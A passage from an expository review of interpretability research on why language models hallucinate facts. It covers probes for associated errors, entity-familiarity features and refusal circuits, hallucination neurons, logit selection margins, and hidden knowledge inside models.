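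The choice of questions limits the number of correct guesses, since a model is much less likely to guess a stranger's date of birth than a stranger's nationality. But the explanation still needs a comparison between unassociated errors and correct answers that depend equally little on the subject. If hidden states reflect dependence on the subject and not truth, a probe should struggle to separate the two groups. If it could still separate them, its score of 0.93 would have to come partly from something more closely related to truth. The experiment would need no new data, because the existing label could be applied to the 3,506 correct answers.

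The label also doesn't specify how an answer depends on the subject. A model might give Kenji Tanaka's father a Japanese name based only on Kenji's name. Blocking attention to that name would change the output, so the error could count as associated. This probably didn't happen often with LLaMA, because only 1 per cent of answers about the least popular subjects were associated errors, even though obscure people have informative names too.

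### How much of a difference remains

In the first version of *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) described the hidden states behind associated errors and correct answers as "indistinguishable" and concluded that there were "no internal cues" to separate them. The version published in July 2026, whose title is a question, describes the states as largely overlapping and the internal cues as "limited". The detection results hardly changed, but the new wording fits them better, because the last-position probe's AUROC of 0.69 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

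It is less clear what the probe detects. The test mixed four kinds of question, and a model may be right more often about fathers than about birth dates. A probe could then score above 0.5 just by recognising the kind of question.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe for correctness with predictions from features of the prompt alone, such as how hard its category of question is. Across all questions, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best prompt-based prediction. Among questions about obscure subjects, it was 2.5 points less accurate, and within single categories the differences were small enough to be chance. Those models were small too, and the comparison used accuracy rather than AUROC, but Cheang and colleagues would need a similar comparison to show that the remaining signal is about truth.

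### Planting the association

One way to avoid the circularity is to create the association in training instead of inferring it from the output. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained small models on half of them and used people from the other half to test hallucination detection.

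Wang and colleagues let a person's surname determine an attribute with probability ρ and otherwise drew the attribute at random. When ρ was 0, surnames gave no information about the attribute, and some detectors worked well. As ρ rose towards 0.9, the AUROC of every kind of detector they tried fell sharply, including probes of hidden states and measures based on output probabilities. Refusal tuning also became less effective, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

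This supports the main claim without relying on a label based on blocked attention. Wang and colleagues changed only the strength of the association, and the errors became harder to detect. But the models had never seen these people, so they were applying a pattern about surnames, as with Kenji Tanaka, rather than retrieving facts about them. A strong association with either the individual or just the name seems to be enough to hide an error.

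Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in models trained on ordinary text. They estimated the strength of an association from how often Wikipedia articles mention the things named in a question together with those named in the model's answer. On two open models with 20 and 30 billion parameters, all the detectors became less accurate as these joint mentions became more frequent, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most frequent joint mentions.

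### Competing associations

An association can make a wrong answer hard to detect even when it isn't the reason the answer is wrong. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, possibly because it had learned a much stronger link between him and the record label.

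Tong and colleagues tested this idea on questions about pairs of scientists. They replaced the numbers for one keyword, such as an award or a university, with average values and measured how much the model's preference between the two candidates shifted. The average shift, on a scale based on log-probabilities, was 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones, so the right answers depended on single keywords at least as much as the wrong ones did.

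The two groups differed more in how the keywords combined. In questions the model got wrong, 19.3 per cent of keyword pairs pushed towards opposite candidates, compared with 13.7 per cent in questions it got right. This resembles the invented sums for Honolulu and Chicago.

In another experiment, Tong and colleagues further trained three models on made-up facts about pairs of fictional people and varied how often one of the facts appeared. The more often it appeared, the more the models favoured the person it belonged to. The effect was large in a Mistral model and small in one from the Llama family, but was in the same direction in all three.

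They then built a detector that finds the most influential keyword in a question and reruns the question without it. If the model's original answer was wrong, its output often shifts towards the right candidate, and if the answer was right, the model usually stops favouring any one candidate. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions whose underlying facts the model had learned, far above the 0.69 that Cheang and colleagues obtained for associated errors.

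The comparison favors the newer method because Tong and colleagues' questions supply two candidate answers, one of them correct, whereas a prompt like "The name of the father of Joe Biden is" supplies none. Still, two answers that look alike in a single run can respond differently when the prompt is disturbed, and Cheang and colleagues probed only undisturbed runs.

### Answers that react differently to noise

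Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, also disturbed the input, but they used open questions and random noise. They asked two Llama models each question five times and kept the questions that a model answered either consistently right or consistently wrong. They then added noise to the numbers that represent the prompt and measured how the gradient changed. This gradient shows how a small change to each weight in the last layer would affect the probability of the model's answer.

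They hypothesize that many different contexts in the training text support a true fact, so the answer stays stable when conditions change slightly, whereas a persistent error depends on a few examples and is more fragile. The AUROC for separating consistent errors from consistent truths ranged from 0.70 to 0.78. The advantage over the best rival method ranged from less than 0.01 to about 0.12, depending on the model and question set.

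Part of this signal could be ordinary confidence, because Liew and colleagues multiply the change in the gradient's direction by the gradient's size, which shrinks as the probability of the answer approaches 1. They concede that the method may flag rare facts as errors, because a model may have memorised them from only a few examples. The method would then measure how well the training text supports an answer, which is related to whether the answer is true but not the same.

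This is consistent with the view that associated errors use the retrieval pathway, because a wrong answer could take the same route through the model as a right one but have weaker support from the training text. But it weakens the stronger claim in the first version of Cheang and colleagues' paper that the model's internals contain no cues at all.

### Two pathways in larger models

Cheang and colleagues studied two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) blocked attention in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and also found two groups, although they sorted something different. They trained a probe to detect false answers from the hidden states, then blocked attention to the important words of the question and checked whether the probe's prediction changed.

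For some answers, the probe's judgement depended on information from the question. For others, the judgement stayed much the same even when Luo and colleagues deleted the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The question-dependent answers were more often correct and tended to be about more popular subjects, which matches the role of fame in Cheang and colleagues' results. But a probe can judge an answer without using the question even if the model used the question to produce it, so the two studies' divisions don't necessarily match.

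Luo and colleagues also improved detection by training a separate probe for each group and weighting the two by which group an answer seemed to belong to. On LLaMA-3-8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.92 on PopQA, a test that includes many obscure subjects, and from 0.70 to 0.75 on questions people typed into Google. A second method, which adjusts attention between the answer and the question, reached 0.94 and 0.79. Luo and colleagues scored all errors together, so the gains may have come mostly from the errors that were already easier to catch. Scoring associated errors separately, as Cheang and colleagues recommend, would show whether they did.

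*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model answered factual questions wrongly, the parts involved in retrieval remained active, but the links between some of them were weaker than when it answered correctly. If most of those errors were unassociated, as most of LLaMA's were, the weaker links may be typical of guesses rather than of errors that draw on knowledge of the subject.

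Outsiders can usually study only the answers of the most capable commercial models. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested a Claude model on questions about pairs of scientists, and asked separately about the two facts needed to choose between them. The model got both facts right for 76 per cent of the questions. It still chose the wrong scientist in 19 per cent of those cases, which accounted for 61 per cent of all its errors. At most 5.5 per cent of its errors occurred when it got both facts wrong. Because every question includes a tempting wrong candidate, these percentages probably overstate how often the model errs in ordinary use despite knowing the relevant facts. The results still show that a much stronger model than LLaMA-3-8B can give wrong answers about subjects it knows well.

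## How a model registers whether it knows an entity

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, completed the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When researchers asked about Batkin's sport in chat format, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. For Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". An unfamiliar name can lead to either a guess or a refusal, and something in the model must distinguish Batkin from Jordan before it starts to reply.

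If a separate component registers whether the model knows an entity, a fault in it could turn a refusal into a false answer. Most of the errors that Cheang and colleagues recorded were unassociated, and a reliable component could have blocked many of them. Evidence for such a component is the strongest support for the view that some hallucinations have their own mechanism.

### Features that respond to familiar names

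A hidden state packs many pieces of information into the same few thousand numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to take them apart. It learns a large dictionary of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each hidden state x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed list of numbers, and almost all of the weights a₁, a₂, … are zero for any given hidden state. Training keeps both the reconstruction error and the number of non-zero weights low. A direction together with its weight is called a feature. Each feature is active on only a small share of text, so researchers can often work out what it responds to by reading that text. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of one direction to the hidden state and running the later layers on the result.

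In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method to look for features that respond to whether a name is familiar. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, complete prompts such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a model can guess some facts about an entity it doesn't know, and can fail on the few facts tested while having learned others.

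They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name and gave every feature a separation score:

separation score = share of known entities that activate the feature − share of unknown entities that activate it

A feature that fired on 90 per cent of known entities and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85. Swapping the two shares gives a second score, used to find features that fire mainly on unknown entities. The best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off.

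To find features that work for every type of name, Ferrando and colleagues chose the known-entity and unknown-entity features with the highest minimum score across the four types. The known-entity feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". They are good but far from perfect detectors. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested them on 800 entities not used to select them and found an AUROC of 0.87 for the known-entity feature and 0.75 for the unknown-entity feature.

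### Steering towards refusal and invention

Ferrando and colleagues then tested the chat version of the model, which Google had trained further to follow instructions and to decline some questions it can't answer. Without steering, it refused some of the 100 questions they asked about unknown entities. When they added the unknown-entity direction, it refused almost all of them, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write to that direction, refusals fell sharply.

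Steering with the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer when the direction was added. The autoencoders came from the base model, before chat training, so chat training probably connected refusal to a signal that was already there. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

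Steering also affected retrieval. Two attention heads that extract attributes, one in layer 18 and one in layer 20, attended more to the name when the entity was known. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced that attention, even for famous names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. This might explain why Yuksekgonul and colleagues had found that weak attention to the subject is associated with errors.

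A model can recognise an entity and still get a particular fact about it wrong, so Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that predict errors. They left out refusals and compared the right and wrong answers of an earlier Gemma chat model. The best feature, read just before the reply begins, distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text it fires on phrases about missing information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". This uncertainty feature is closer to a hallucination detector than an entity-recognition feature is, but they didn't sort the errors by how much each depended on the subject, so it may mostly detect guesses about unfamiliar names.

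### Refusal as the default

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, part of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, proposed a circuit that would explain these results. They built attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are diagrams of how features raise or lower one another, and the output, on a single prompt. The graphs for Batkin and Jordan suggest the following steps:

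1. Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, which make an apology more probable. This happens on any chat prompt, so refusal is the default.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model has learned about the person, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the features from the first two steps.
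4. Meanwhile, the word "sport" raises the scores of sports in general, and features specific to Jordan raise the score of "basketball".

The name Batkin doesn't trigger the third step, so the apology scores higher than any sport. The circuit blocks an answer unless the name is familiar.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by intervening on the features. When they activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse to answer about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an effect. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

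Haiku can also answer when it should decline. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the study. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model refused to name a paper by Karpathy.

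The wrong title looks like an associated hallucination, since Karpathy and the paper both have strong ties to deep learning. It is also the clearest example of a gate failing to block a hallucination. But the example comes from one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues say they present cases where their method worked. They also doubt that the circuit amounts to much self-knowledge, since it may only estimate from the name's familiarity whether the model is likely to have the answer.

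### Familiar names and reliable facts

If the gate responds to familiarity, it can help only as far as familiarity predicts accuracy. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* measured familiarity and accuracy in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For athletes, cities, writers and musicians, it used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The prompt was "Who is …?" (or "What is …?" for cities), with an instruction to answer in one sentence.

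A probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. The study also sampled five answers about each athlete and had another model grade those about famous athletes. The table shows the number of athletes for whom all five answers passed. The lenient grader accepted answers that omitted facts or were cut off by the length limit, but not answers that invented achievements.

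| Model size | Probe's AUROC, famous against invented athletes | Fully correct, strict grading | Fully correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

A probe on even the smallest model's hidden states separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, although the model usually got the facts about famous athletes wrong. In a typical error, it credited the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. The probe separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, so odd spellings in the invented names can't explain its success.

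Predicting which famous athletes a model would get wrong was much harder. Where there were enough right and wrong cases to compare, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, with no consistent pattern across models or grading rules. Most of these comparisons involved one model and 42 athletes, so even the highest figure is weak evidence.

The distinction also had almost no effect on the models' answers. Out of 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged, although a third of the athletes didn't exist. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it didn't prevent them. On the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. A model can therefore have a clear familiarity signal whether or not that signal leads to refusals, and whether it does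 probably depends on how its developers trained it.

### Whether the model uses these features

Che and Li asked whether the features identified by Ferrando and colleagues serve this function in normal use. They first repeated the steering experiment on 400 questions about unknown entities. Strong steering raised the share of answers in which the model declined to answer or expressed ignorance from 33 to 79 per cent, confirming the original result.

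But such steering adds a change about twice as large as the hidden state itself. Che and Li therefore set the unknown-entity feature, at the last token of the name, to a high value that occurs on ordinary prompts. Refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. When they used the value that the original steering had produced, which was higher than any they saw on ordinary prompts, refusals rose by 12 points.

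Another experiment paired 148 questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones. Gemma refused 28 percentage points more often when the entity was unknown. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the questions about unknown entities into those about known ones reproduced only 12 per cent of that difference, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5 per cent. Neither effect was clearly above zero. The two features can cause refusals when researchers change their values by a large amount, but they seem to contribute little otherwise.

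Familiarity may still influence refusal. Che and Li averaged the hidden states for known and for unknown entities and used the difference between the averages as a single, broader direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying natural values along this direction reproduced 89 per cent of the difference in refusals, so the signal was nearly enough to cause them. Yet giving unknown entities the values of known ones removed only 7 per cent of the difference, perhaps because other components carry the same information. In Gemma, the copying reproduced only 27 per cent of the difference, while giving unknown entities the known values removed 61 per cent. Both models probably have a gate, but it is spread more widely than one feature at one position.

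Two other studies found that directions that detect familiarity affect the output differently. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), steering along such a direction raised refusals from 24 to 100 per cent in one test and lowered them from 73 per cent to zero in another. Random directions of the same size only turned the output into nonsense. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the direction that perfectly separated invented places such as "Norlandia" from real ones made refusal words less probable, and removing it barely changed the model's predictions. Evidently, a hidden state can contain several directions that separate the familiar from the unfamiliar, and not all of them lead to refusal. In Millière and Buckner's terms, the Norlandia direction meets the information condition but not the use condition.

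### Neurons that predict hallucination

Other researchers look for the cause in individual neurons, which here means the learned patterns in a feed-forward block. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without refusing. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its block's output as the model produced the answer, and trained a classifier that had to rely on very few neurons.

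In six models, a set of "H-neurons", fewer than one in a thousand of all neurons, distinguished right from wrong trivia answers with 70 to 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for the same number of random neurons. For questions about invented things, their accuracy was as high as 97 per cent in one model but only 43 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, worse than guessing. The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, so chat training hadn't created them.

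Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, and to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. They also followed misleading documents and harmful instructions more often. The researchers call this over-compliance and suggest that hallucination is one case of it, because the model supplies an answer when it should decline. This resembles the gate, which also concerns whether a model goes along with a request. But none of the four tests measured whether the neurons cause errors on plain factual questions.

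Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and found that detection worked again, with an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia questions. However, for 19 of the 22 neurons they identified across three question sets, other neurons' activity closely rose and fell with theirs. The classifier had picked a few neurons from larger groups, so it hadn't located a unique source of hallucination. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, similarly found that large enough random sets of neurons predicted errors almost as well as selected ones.

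When Cavus and colleagues switched off nine of the neurons, accuracy on trivia questions fell slightly, from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. Accuracy should have risen if the neurons caused false answers, but the result isn't decisive because refusals were counted as wrong. If the model declined more often, as the over-compliance account predicts, accuracy could have fallen even if the model gave fewer false answers.

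A single set of neurons also probably doesn't cover every kind of error. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers in six domains. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.78 in the domain they were trained on but only 0.56 in other domains. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination isn't a single mechanism. But their domains included moral judgement, the tone of financial news and security flaws in code, and a wrong answer about any of these is not a factual hallucination. The classifiers that Gao and colleagues trained transferred fairly well between trivia and biomedical questions, which both test facts.

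### Whether to answer and what to answer

When Haiku made its error about Karpathy, his familiar name weakened the default refusal, and his ties to deep learning made a famous paper in that field a probable answer. Lindsey and colleagues changed only the first of these and Haiku refused to answer, so the weakened refusal was one cause of the error. Michaelian separates faults in producing a memory from faults in monitoring it, and the weakened refusal was a fault in monitoring. Someone who thinks hallucination has a distinct mechanism can cite the default refusal, which has its own function and sometimes fails.

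But the gate was also open for Jordan, when the answer was correct. If Karpathy had written the paper, the same features could have let through a true answer. Since the gate is open in both correct recall and this kind of hallucination, it can't be what makes one answer true and the other false. Similarly, a student who overestimates how much history she knows will leave fewer exam questions blank and make more mistakes. Her overconfidence explains why she gave a date for a battle, but not why she wrote 1812 instead of 1815.

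Models also hallucinate when there is no gate. Haiku named pickleball as Batkin's sport when the prompt wasn't in chat format. A small independent experiment, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, found no default refusal in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, and the model's most probable answer for Batkin's sport was golf. A model without a gate guesses when given an unfamiliar name, and the gate is a later addition that sometimes prevents this.

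The attention results of Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the same signal also controls retrieval, which would make this separation between whether to answer and what to answer less clear. But those results came from strong steering, and another experiment by Che and Li gives a reason to doubt that the signal controls retrieval. They asked Gemma 500 questions in two versions, one with a common name, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free", and one with a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Answers were 11.2 percentage points more accurate with the common name. When Che and Li copied the whole hidden state for the common name into the prompt with the alias, accuracy rose by 10.6 points. When they copied only the value of the known-entity feature, accuracy didn't rise.

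## Wrong answers given when the right one can be read inside the model

A familiarity signal can affect whether a model answers at all, but whether it names Honolulu or Chicago depends on which token has the higher logit. Sometimes the wrong token has the higher logit even though researchers can find traces of the right answer in the hidden states, or the model answers correctly when the question is worded differently. Missing knowledge doesn't explain these errors well, so they are a better test of the dispute about mechanism than guesses about unfamiliar people.

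### The selection margin

The *selection margin* is the difference between two logits:

margin = logit of the correct token − logit of its strongest rival

In the invented sums for Obama's birthplace, the margin was 0.5 when the model answered "Honolulu" and −0.5 when it answered "Chicago".

The matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits holds a fixed vector for each token. A token's logit is the length of its vector multiplied by how far the hidden state extends in that vector's direction. The second factor is the token's *support*, and it is the only one that varies from prompt to prompt.

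Suppose Honolulu's arrow has length 2 and its support is 2, so its logit is 4, and Chicago's logit is 5. The margin is 4 − 5 = −1. Raising Honolulu's support to 3 raises its logit to 6. But the two cities' arrows probably point partly in the same direction, so the change also raises Chicago's logit, say by 0.5. The margin is now 6 − 5.5 = 0.5, and the model outputs "Honolulu". If Chicago's logit had started at 6, it would have risen to 6.5, and the model would still have output "Chicago".

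### Finding the right answer in the middle layers

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used this margin to study errors in eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 questions from PopQA, with three worked examples before each question. They counted a failure whenever the first token of the right answer didn't have the highest logit among tokens that contain a letter or digit. Each model failed on 358 to 426 questions.

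They then looked for the right token in the hidden states between 40 and 90 per cent of the way through the layers, using three readers:

- The logit lens scores every token, as in the experiments of Geva and colleagues.
- Before applying the lens, a tuned reader translates the state into the form it would probably have at the final layer.
- A trained probe scores candidate tokens, after learning from other questions to pick out the right answer.

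A failure counted as readable if the right token's best score beat the best score of every decoy. The decoys were the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions of the same type. For a question about Obama's birthplace, they would be the first tokens of other people's birthplaces.

| Reader | Readable failures, range across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2% to 41.8% |
| Tuned reader | 33.3% to 42.5% |
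| Trained probe | 27.2% to 30.8% |
| All three at once | 9.8% to 16.0% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10.0% to 14.9% |

The last row is the scrambled-label control, which did little better than chance: a token would beat eight decoys by luck one time in nine, or 11 per cent. The trained probe beat the control by 14 to 21 percentage points. The hidden states therefore contain information about the right answer in some failures, although the readers often find it in different ones.

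Readability is a fairly weak condition, however, because the right token has to outrank other people's birthplaces but not the wrong answer the model gives. If a middle layer ranks Chicago first, Honolulu second and eight unrelated cities below them, Honolulu counts as readable. One would expect this ranking in an associated hallucination, where the subject raises the scores of several cities. Honolulu may therefore be readable without ever having ranked above Chicago.

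Ruscio and Thompson also tested whether the readable information affects the output. In five newer Qwen models, they removed the right token's direction from the hidden state at the layer where the logit lens read that token best. The final margin fell by 1.6 to 3.8 logits more than when they removed a random direction. This is some evidence that the information meets Millière and Buckner's use condition. But each layer adds to the hidden state, so whatever is removed stays missing at the end unless a later layer restores it. Part of the drop may therefore come from the subtraction itself, not from later layers using the information.

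### Raising the support for the right answer

In their main experiment, Ruscio and Thompson tested what would happen if the right token had its usual support. For each model, they took the median support of the right token across the questions the model answered correctly, then gave the right token that much support in the final hidden state of every failure.

The right token now ranked first in 83.0 to 92.2 per cent of failures. Moving the hidden state the same distance in a random direction put the right token first in at most 0.6 per cent. Setting only the rival's support to its usual level did so in 2.6 to 7.6 per cent, so an unusually strong rival was rarely the only reason for the failure.

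Most of the remaining failures resembled the case in which Chicago starts at 6. One can calculate from the unedited state whether the original rival will still be ahead after the edit. Across the eight models, the rival stayed ahead in 7 to 16 per cent of failures. In the newer Qwen models, the edit worked for 47 per cent of failures at 0.6 billion parameters and 85 per cent at 14 billion.

These numbers come from a revised version of the paper. A model rescales its final hidden state once before computing the logits, but the original code rescaled it twice. The resulting scores agreed with the model's own top token in only 16 to 88 per cent of checks, compared with 96 to 100 per cent after the correction. The original version reported that raising the support almost never worked in one Qwen model; the revised figure is 90.7 per cent. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew their claim that some models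 fail because the right answer is weak and others because the rival is strong.

The edit shows that the model selects the right token when that token has enough support, but not why the support was low. Ruscio and Thompson had to know the right answer to make the edit. Raising a false city's support to the same level might well have made the model output that city. The random direction doesn't rule this out, because it favours no particular token.

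Using the logit lens, Ruscio and Thompson paired readable and unreadable failures with similar margins. The edit corrected the readable ones *less* often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, and the difference was clear in five. This is direct evidence that the edit doesn't simply release an answer the model was about to give, because readable failures should then be easier to correct. In many unreadable cases, the edit may have supplied information that the model lacked.

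Getting the first token right often didn't lead to the right full answer, either. When the models continued from the edited state, the full answer was correct in only 30.5 to 38.0 per cent of failures. Ruscio and Thompson edited only the first step, and a first token such as "John" fits many names. Even a correct full answer may be weak evidence of stored knowledge, because a distinctive first fragment sometimes leaves only one plausible ending.

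### The same question in another layout

Ruscio and Thompson asked the same questions in four layouts, such as with "Question" and "Answer" written out or shortened to "Q" and "A". In each of the eight models, they found 18 to 45 cases in which one layout produced the right answer and another failed. The fact and the answer were the same in both layouts, so missing information is a poor explanation for the failures. However, a few of the right answers may have been lucky, since each question had four attempts.

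They reran the failing version but replaced the hidden state at the last position, three quarters of the way through the layers, with the one from the successful version. The right first token then scored highest in 55.6 to 88.9 per cent of cases. A state from a successful run on a different question had this effect in at most 12 per cent, so the transferred support is specific to the fact. This is unsurprising, since Agarwal's experiments had shown that transferring a late hidden state also transfers the answer.

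Transferring the outputs of particular components is more informative. Late feed-forward blocks alone recovered 50 to 90 per cent of cases, compared with at most 10 per cent when the outputs came from a different question. Late attention alone recovered 24 to 64 per cent, but did clearly better than its control in only two of the eight models. Outputs from the middle layers recovered 39 to 74 per cent. Yu and colleagues had traced extraction errors mainly to attention in upper layers, so the two studies' findings don't agree on a single weak point.

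A general preference for common words explains few of these errors on its own. The average of a model's final hidden states across all questions tended to favour frequent tokens, and in 67 to 82 per cent of failures it favoured the wrong token over the right one. But removing the direction associated with frequency made the right token win in only 1.7 to 5.4 per cent of failures.

### Hidden knowledge

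Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models store more facts than they express. They measure knowledge of a fact by taking every pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculating

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

The score can be external, such as the model's probability of producing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether that answer is correct. It can also come from a probe that reads the hidden state after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. A model has *hidden knowledge* if the probe gives a higher average K than any external score.

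They tested three open models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question they drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the right one if it was missing. The probe gave a higher K for every model and type of question, by 40 per cent on average. The average gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama.

In one example, the question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58, a probability of 0.76. "Volvo" got 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Pairing each of these two right answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Probability ranked three of them correctly, so K was 0.375, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

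For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2 per cent under stricter conditions, which also excluded right answers in other wordings. This limits how much repeated sampling can help. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, but adding the missing right answers to the candidates would have raised it to 32.0 per cent.

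These results are closer to recognition than to recall. Someone who can't remember a colleague's name may still pick it out of a list. The probe reads a state that the model computes only after "Volvo Buses" is in its input, and no such state exists when the model answers "BMW". Hidden knowledge therefore doesn't show that the model came close to giving the right answer when it failed. Such a probe may also detect something that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself.

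### Stored facts that large models fail to recall

Much larger models also fail to recall facts they seem to store. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the answer. They counted it as known only if the model also correctly answered four questions about it. Two asked for the fact in its original direction and two in reverse, for example which club hosted Oasis's first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

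By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately. In models built to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that they had failed to recall immediately. It recovered at most 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't stored.

The test for storage is more lenient than the test for recall. It provides many cues in a passage of about 100 words, and one success is enough to count a fact as stored, whereas missing any of the four questions counts as a recall failure. Still, this difference can't easily explain why stored facts are harder to recall when they are obscure. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of facts from the least viewed pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most viewed. It directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the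 stored facts from the least viewed pages and 84.6 per cent of those from the most viewed.

LLaMA-3-8B made almost only unassociated errors about the least popular people, which suggests that it had little to retrieve. But a larger model could make the same kind of error about someone whose details are in its weights, because it fails to retrieve them when asked. Blocking attention to the name would show that stored information didn't influence the answer, but not that it was absent.

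### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tried to separate these causes in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had a model answer each trivia question six times after three correct examples. They counted the model as knowing the fact if all six answers were right and as ignorant of it if none were, and they excluded questions with mixed results.

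They then put the known questions into four new settings and counted how often the model now got them wrong:

| Setting | Known questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual and precise | 4% to 12% |
| A request written in the style of some invented person | 4% to 13% |
| A story with typing errors about two students taking a hard test | 4% to 14% |
| Three questions with false answers before the real one | 11% to 24% |

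The false answers in the last setting prompt the model to keep making mistakes, so its errors there aren't clear examples of factual hallucination. The instruction to be precise is a fairer test. With the ordinary prompt, Mistral correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but when told to be precise, it answered "Pacific Ocean".

Adding another instruction to answer accurately corrected 9 to 51 per cent of errors made despite knowledge, but at most 3.2 per cent of errors from ignorance. Some of this difference follows from how the errors were labelled, since the model had just answered every question in the first group correctly six times under a different prompt. In practice, rewording a question can still help the model give a fact it can already produce, but does almost nothing when it lacks the fact.

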